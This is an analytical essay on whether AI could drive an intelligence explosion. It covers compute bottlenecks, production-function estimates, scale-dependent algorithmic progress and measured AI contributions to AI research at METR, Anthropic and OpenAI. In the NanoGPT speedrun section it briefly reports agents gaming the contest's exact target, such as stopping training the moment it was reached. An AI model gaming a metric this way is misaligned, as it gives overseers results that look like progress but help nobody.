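Early scores on a test capped at 100 per cent are a poor guide to later ones. Suppose a model starts at 5 per cent and its ratio of right to wrong answers triples with each new version. Its scores will be 5, 14, 32, 59, 81, 93, 97 and 99 per cent. Someone who sees only the first two scores might expect slow progress, and someone who sees only the last two might think progress has stopped, although the ratio tripled each time.

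The economist Bryan Caplan lost a bet this way. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would get an A by 2029. GPT-4 got one two months later.

GPQA scores are now near the maximum. By Dubach's figures, GPT-5 scored 88.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3 per cent. The gain is only about six points, but it halves the error rate, from 11.6 to 5.7 per cent, though the two models took the test under different conditions. No future model can add another six points, so the chart will look flat however good models become.

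Slowly falling loss can be just as misleading. A hundredfold increase in compute can lower loss only slightly yet greatly increase capability, as the Chinchilla formula and the ECI showed earlier.

Doubts about scaling grew after February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 calculations to continue it. The best ECI score has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived as it did before, but anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs would have seen a stall.

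The sceptics were right that models without reasoning training had been improving slowly, but they mistook weak returns from one way of using compute for a limit on AI as a whole. A real stall would show up on several tests at once, including tests that the best models still mostly fail.

### Why inputs and capability are easy to confuse

Logarithmic axes obscure how much more compute each step takes. On Aschenbrenner's graph, equal vertical distances mean equal multiples of effective compute, but a reader who sees the ladder of abilities beside it can easily mistake them for equal gains in ability. A sceptic can also plot loss against compute on linear axes and get a line that looks almost flat.

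The word "exponential" adds to the confusion because people use it for anything that grows quickly. Kurzweil describes the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but exponential growth has no such phase. It continues at a constant percentage rate, and the point where the curve starts to look vertical depends on the chart's scale.

Effective compute is especially confusing because it is both an output of AI research and an input to it. Better algorithms raise it, and it is also used to train the next model. Aschenbrenner notes that every tenfold gain in training efficiency gives researchers ten times as much effective compute for experiments. A model of the self-improvement loop can legitimately include both roles, but they mean that "a decade of progress in a year" can refer to calculations saved, which leaves open what the resulting AI could do.

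Inputs are also easier to measure than capability. Dollars and calculations mean much the same from one year to the next, but researchers have to keep replacing benchmarks as models master them. Of the six headline figures on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page in November 2026, five concern chips, data centres or training compute, and one measures capability.

### A checklist for arguments about takeoff

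1. What exactly is growing? Chips, workers, code and effective compute are not capability.
2. What evidence connects that quantity to the ability in the conclusion, and does it reach that far or stop at an easier test?
3. Would the trend look the same if only money, chips and staff were growing?
4. If the argument counts AI workers, how much faster does it assume research gets when their number doubles?
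5. Does the growth rate itself keep rising, or has it jumped once?
6. If progress seems to have stopped, does the test still have room for higher scores, and have other tests stopped rising too?

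## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

A huge AI workforce could run short of computing power, as academic researchers do today. AI research requires both thinking up ideas and running experiments to find out which ones work. A loop in software increases the amount of thinking but not the number of chips available for experiments.

Many models of an intelligence explosion leave out the compute needed for experiments. Tadepalli, for instance, counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, but acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress.

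### How laboratories divide their compute

Leading laboratories already spend much more of their research budgets on experiments than on training finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies on leaked figures that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

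In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
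| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are rough, and they measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

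### The sixfold cap

To work out how much extra thinking can achieve with fixed compute, economists use a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. If thinking and compute have equal weight, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, which economists call research labour. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, Y is the average of K and L, and enough thinking can make up for any lack of compute. If ρ is 0, Y is the square root of K × L, so extra thinking always helps, but with diminishing returns. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of progress, however much thinking is added.

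Y approaches that maximum as L grows without limit and K stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, this is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so unlimited research labour makes progress about six times as fast. The table shows how much faster progress gets as research labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
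|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The rows hardly differ for a tenfold increase in labour. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast therefore fits all of them, so it isn't evidence for or against a later cap.

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes an argument from Epoch AI that used this study. Epoch AI argued that if labour and capital were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as in factories, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached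 the tenfold figure, and his sixfold cap is a reconstruction of the argument.

Near the cap, a larger AI workforce no longer speeds up research, so the feedback disappears. The growth exponent in Jones's equation falls back to 1 − β, its value for a fixed number of human researchers, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A sixfold cap on the speed-up would therefore rule out an explosion, but it would still allow six years of gains in one year. If efficiency normally triples each year, those gains would multiply it by 729.

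### Davidson's replies

Davidson considers a shortage of compute the best objection to a software explosion, but he thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

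The economic estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With ρ at −0.4, that change alone would reach the sixfold cap. Eight guesses are not strong evidence, but they suggest that the cap is too low.

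Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that it is below 30. With unlimited thinking, a laboratory could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and make all its software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent for most of these. But this is a judgement about the disputed question itself, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low maximum.

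Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding out which new research methods work could itself require experiments.

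A stronger reply is that experiments come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, and twice as many AI researchers. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. The cap then disappears, and acceleration again depends on whether r, the return to research effort, is above 1. This requires the compute needed per experiment to fall as quickly as the compute needed per AI researcher. That isn't guaranteed, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers use compute to run trained ones.

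A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms then wouldn't let a laboratory run more useful experiments, because it would use them to train a more capable model with the same compute, and the next experiments would have to match that model. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments, unless the growth of training runs produced much of the measured progress.

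Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, compute would barely limit the early stages of an intelligence explosion, but could stop it after efficiency had improved by a few orders of magnitude. He estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Evidence from what AI companies buy

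In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. Their dataset has 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. If each is of little use without the other, that share should fall, because companies still need researchers to go with the cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ below 1 means that progress has a maximum speed.

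They estimated σ in two ways, one using total research compute and the other using the number of experiments as large as the company's main training runs that this compute could support.

| What the researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for poor data | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 | Thinking can replace compute |
| Frontier-size experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | Thinking can't replace experiments |

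σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing. Even with the larger standard errors, the 95 per cent ranges don't overlap, running from about 1.3 to 3.9 for compute and from about −0.9 to 0.7 for experiments.

Data from the same companies can support opposite answers, depending on whether compute is measured in calculations or in frontier-size experiments. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Under the first measure, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, since the price of a calculation fell, but under the second they were paying more for something they couldn't do without, because the price of a frontier-size experiment rose.

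Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and they urge caution about both. Their weakest data are on research compute. They had one reported figure, for OpenAI in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff figures include people who do no research, and they had to guess many of the wages and treat all researchers as equally good. The estimates don't settle whether there is a cap, but they show how much the answer depends on the size of the experiments that researchers need.

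### Methods that work best at large scale

Even if AI researchers could find better algorithms with few experiments, those algorithms might need large amounts of training compute to be useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate the role of compute, Gundlach and colleagues recreated some of the past steps in language model development and tried to find out which inventions were responsible for that gain.

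They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One at a time, they replaced components such as the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or the way it keeps track of word order with older or simpler versions. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. All of them together, along with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Counting published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, including better data, raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

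Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy prediction target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the fitted curves to about 10^22 calculations, the amount of compute they give for a notable model in 2023.

| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
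|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings. On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using a couple of inventions with more and more compute.

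It also means that the measured pace of progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year but never changes the design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The measured efficiency of its algorithms would rise by about 63 per cent a year with LSTMs as the baseline, but would stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Historical estimates of r may therefore include gains that came from extra compute rather than research, which would make a loop on fixed hardware look stronger than it is.

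The size of the effect is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, so the comparison at 2023 scale extrapolates the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI points out that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test data selection or reasoning models. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's assessment, thinks improvements in data explain recent progress better, because capabilities kept improving even when training compute grew little. But the growth of the Transformer's advantage from 7.9 to 29 times was measured directly, and it shows that algorithmic efficiency varies with scale.

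### A ceiling set by training compute

If capability depends only on effective compute, A × T, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms have their full effect until A reaches T, and then have no effect until T grows.

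| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, algorithms are 100 times as good as in the second, but capability is the same. In the fourth, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability 100-fold, because the company can now use more of what its researchers have found. If AI followed this formula, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before capability rose.

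A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still raise T, up to a limit. If final training runs take only a tenth of its research compute, it could make one run up to about ten times as large by giving up its experiments. It could do this only once, and would have no compute left to test new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the ceiling. Because compute was growing and laboratories wanted ways to use it, researchers may have found mainly methods that work best at large scale. If they expected compute to stay fixed, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If enough such methods exist, a loop could run fast without more hardware.

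The reply is plausible, but the leading laboratories' history can't confirm it, because their compute has grown throughout. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Some methods might even do worse than the old ones until they are tried on a big model. The smaller experiments that Davidson suggests AI researchers could rely on would then work well for some kinds of improvement but miss those that have mattered most so far.

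### What slower growth in compute would do

Compute is more likely to grow more slowly than to stop growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what this would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of researchers. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of compute. This gives

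growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where the growth rates are continuously compounded and e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. They estimate e at about 0.45 and use a λ/β of about 0.95, so each doubling of compute brings about 0.9 doublings of the horizon. Roughly half of that comes from larger training runs and half from the better algorithms that extra experiments produce. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

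Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family uses the same methods at every size. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off a little for the largest models. The researchers don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. A model that could complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that could complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the existing trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute also diminish, a one-week horizon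 would come seven years late instead of two.

These forecasts can't settle whether a software explosion is possible, because the model's assumptions rule one out. Compute is the only input to research in the model, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference. Including human staff as a second input changes little, since halving the growth of compute would then reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

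Progress has already been faster than the model implies. The horizon used to grow 3.3-fold a year and now grows about tenfold, if the latest doubling time is right. In the model, compute would have had to grow more than tenfold a year to produce this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the share used for research fell to about half. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster, but even after allowing for cheaper chips, Epoch AI's figures imply that its compute grew no more than about sixfold a year.

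Something besides the amount of compute, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own contribution to research, has therefore raised the pace of progress. This is evidence against a fixed link between compute and progress. But the whole speedup happened while compute was still growing several-fold a year, so it doesn't show how far the loop could go without more chips.

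## What AI has added to AI research so far

In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and its researchers estimated that AI let them get about four times as much done. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three figures are for the same company in roughly the same period, so estimates of AI's contribution depend heavily on what one measures.

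### Code, agents and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, according to the company. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more if scripts and experimental code are included. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 but has since risen eightfold.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's pay.

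For this reason METR separates AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing code and four on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, so the engineer does old tasks 1.8 times as fast. If the engineer still codes for four hours a day, they write ten times as much code, but much of the extra code may be for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

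Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues (2026) that eight times as much code still implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. In the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, for example, an eightfold rise in coding output raises total output by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of working time spent coding. This factor is 2 if coding takes a third of the time and 2.8 if it takes half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

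His argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. METR's *Notes* give reason to doubt this, reporting that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

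According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

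Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents.

People still have to direct the agents. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. But the agents seem to have removed some smaller obstacles. Researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

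### Whether people get more done

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to decide at random when people may use it. From February to June 2025, METR did this for each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers worked on in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

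The trial was small, the tools are now old, and developers who know their code very well may have the least to gain from help, so we can't tell from its result whether AI slows down researchers today. The gap between AI's actual effect on the developers' speed and the effect they believed it had matters more, because most later productivity figures are self-reported.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the results were hard to interpret. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed those who expected the most from AI, which probably made its effect look smaller. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants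 ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from 30 November, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

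That is a large difference for models released four months apart. But the task had a single score to improve, which suits AI well. Reaching the same result in 55 per cent of the time also doesn't mean achieving 1.8 times as much in a full day, because later improvements are usually harder to find. And the pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how their work compared with working without AI. Across several versions of the question, the median respondent said that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The median respondent also said that AI multiplied their speed by 3. One would expect this difference if people spend part of the time they save on less valuable tasks.

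The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey and the trial could both be right, since the two groups did different work, but the survey respondents may well have overestimated their gains, as the trial participants did. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

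Anthropic's figure of about four comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes tasks people took on only because they had AI, but their estimates could still be wrong, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answers and framing.

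### Tasks with a fixed goal

AI's largest measured gains come from tasks that have a clear score. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

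The factor of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. But it does show that newer models are far better at this kind of work than older ones, and probably better than people given a day to do it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a faster way to do one of the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. According to Google's May 2025 announcement, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), this made the routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the routine had taken only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1 per cent saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but algorithmic efficiency normally improves by that much in a few days if it triples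 every year.

OpenAI later reported a bigger gain in running models. GPT-5.6 Sol started and monitored the training of a small helper model that made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

Agents can also design their own experiments if people set the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

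To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

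Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher at about a quarter of all decisions. So AI could already be useful as a second opinion, but a laboratory that let it make every choice would often do worse. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

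AI models score well on set tasks but don't yet do an employee's work reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met Epoch AI's standard for its staff, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Improving code that experts have already worked on for years is a harder test than speeding up code with obvious faults. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. At least one of their inventions, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters, is now widely used outside the contest.

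People did nearly all of this. The first 82 records, up to April 2026, came from 38 contributors, ten of whom account for 90 per cent of the speed-up. METR (2026) found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. The agents were built specially for this kind of research, and METR judged their contributions relatively shallow. By August there were five such records. Contestants may also have used AI without mentioning it.

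To compare agents with people, METR first estimated what human progress costs. It asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which they estimated had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR then had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and corrected the model's estimates upwards to match the contributors' own. With that correction, recent records took about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

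The true total could be much higher than METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on the contest. The estimate leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the records, and about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year.

The cost of cutting training time by a further 1 per cent also changed surprisingly little as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this would put β close to zero, which would imply that ideas were barely getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records had cost far less, about $200 for each 1 per cent, because contestants could copy known methods.

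METR then let six models work alone on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on AI use and chips over five days. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000.

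The agents did better than people at small budgets. METR calls the budget at which the two do equally well the expenditure horizon, and estimated it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates depend heavily on the guess about human costs. The horizons would be $120 and $160 if people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, and $14,400 and $9,400 if the same gain cost $10,000.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of their costs in most runs, while METR counted only labour costs for the human contributors. The two contributors had each spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. METR thinks a thriftier set-up would have reduced the agents' costs but not helped them find much more.

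The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' findings and would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load training data, the "coolest one" and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", meaning small changes to settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. Some changes exploited the contest's exact target, for example by stopping training the moment the model reached it, and wouldn't help anyone train another model.

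In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, largely because Mythos performed strongly on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Why an agent's gains may run out

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget may not deliver ten times the gain on a $10,000 budget. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why by comparing the agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach, but only people, who are slower, can climb to the higher branches. Once the robot has picked the apples within its reach, running it for longer or buying a second one adds nothing.

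Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value. People can find any of them for $2,500 each. An AI agent can find only 20 of them, at $100 each. The table shows how many improvements each budget buys.

| Budget | People alone | Agent alone | Agent first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 20 | 23 |
| $50,000 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| $202,000 | 81 | 20 | 100 |

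The agent starts out 25 times as productive as people, and its expenditure horizon is $50,000. Yet finding all 100 improvements costs $250,000 without the agent and $202,000 with it, a saving of only about a fifth. A test that stopped at $2,000 would greatly exaggerate how much the agent could help a laboratory.

When a better model arrives, it can find a few improvements that earlier models could not, and progress jumps again. On this account, AI's contribution depends on how many more improvements each new generation can find and how often new generations arrive. Adding more agents of the same generation soon stops helping.

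The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem if other agents have already worked on it, but not if only people have. The March record in METR's test already contained AI contributions, so agents might have gained more from code that only people had written.

The NanoGPT results only partly fit the model. The older agents stopped improving early, as the model predicts. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Their returns diminished steeply, with each doubling of spending adding roughly the same gain. If agents' returns ever diminished no faster than people's, the curves for agents and people might never cross, and the expenditure horizon would lose its meaning. METR notes that AI research would then be automated by many definitions, provided this held across all the work that goes into a leading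 model.

### Signs of AI in the public record

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be coming faster. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect every public series of discoveries it could find and check whether their pace had changed around January 2026, a likely turning point. METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

The clearest change was in computer security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Those of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had a part in most of the increase at both projects. By one company's count, the number of known flaws rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. That gap may yet close,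 because attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. METR found only weak evidence that mathematicians were solving important problems faster, but that finding soon became outdated when AI resolved many of the field's most discussed open problems that autumn.

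METR followed seven long-running series on algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The series covered NanoGPT, software that solves planning problems, and the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, among others. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, which wasn't an outstanding improvement for that contest.

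One of the seven series has since changed sharply. It tracks the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Six human improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by just 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. The drop to 2.25 was about 50 times as large as the six earlier improvements combined. The exponent only describes how the work grows as tables get ever larger, so the new method won't necessarily make AI training cheaper.

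METR was puzzled that the other series showed so little, since one research team had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried in January. One possible explanation is that the other areas get less money. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million of AI use for finding and fixing security flaws, more than anyone spends on Stockfish. Another is secrecy, which matters more for the self-improvement loop. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 will help outsiders develop leading language models. The public record could therefore stay flat while methods inside the laboratories improved quickly.

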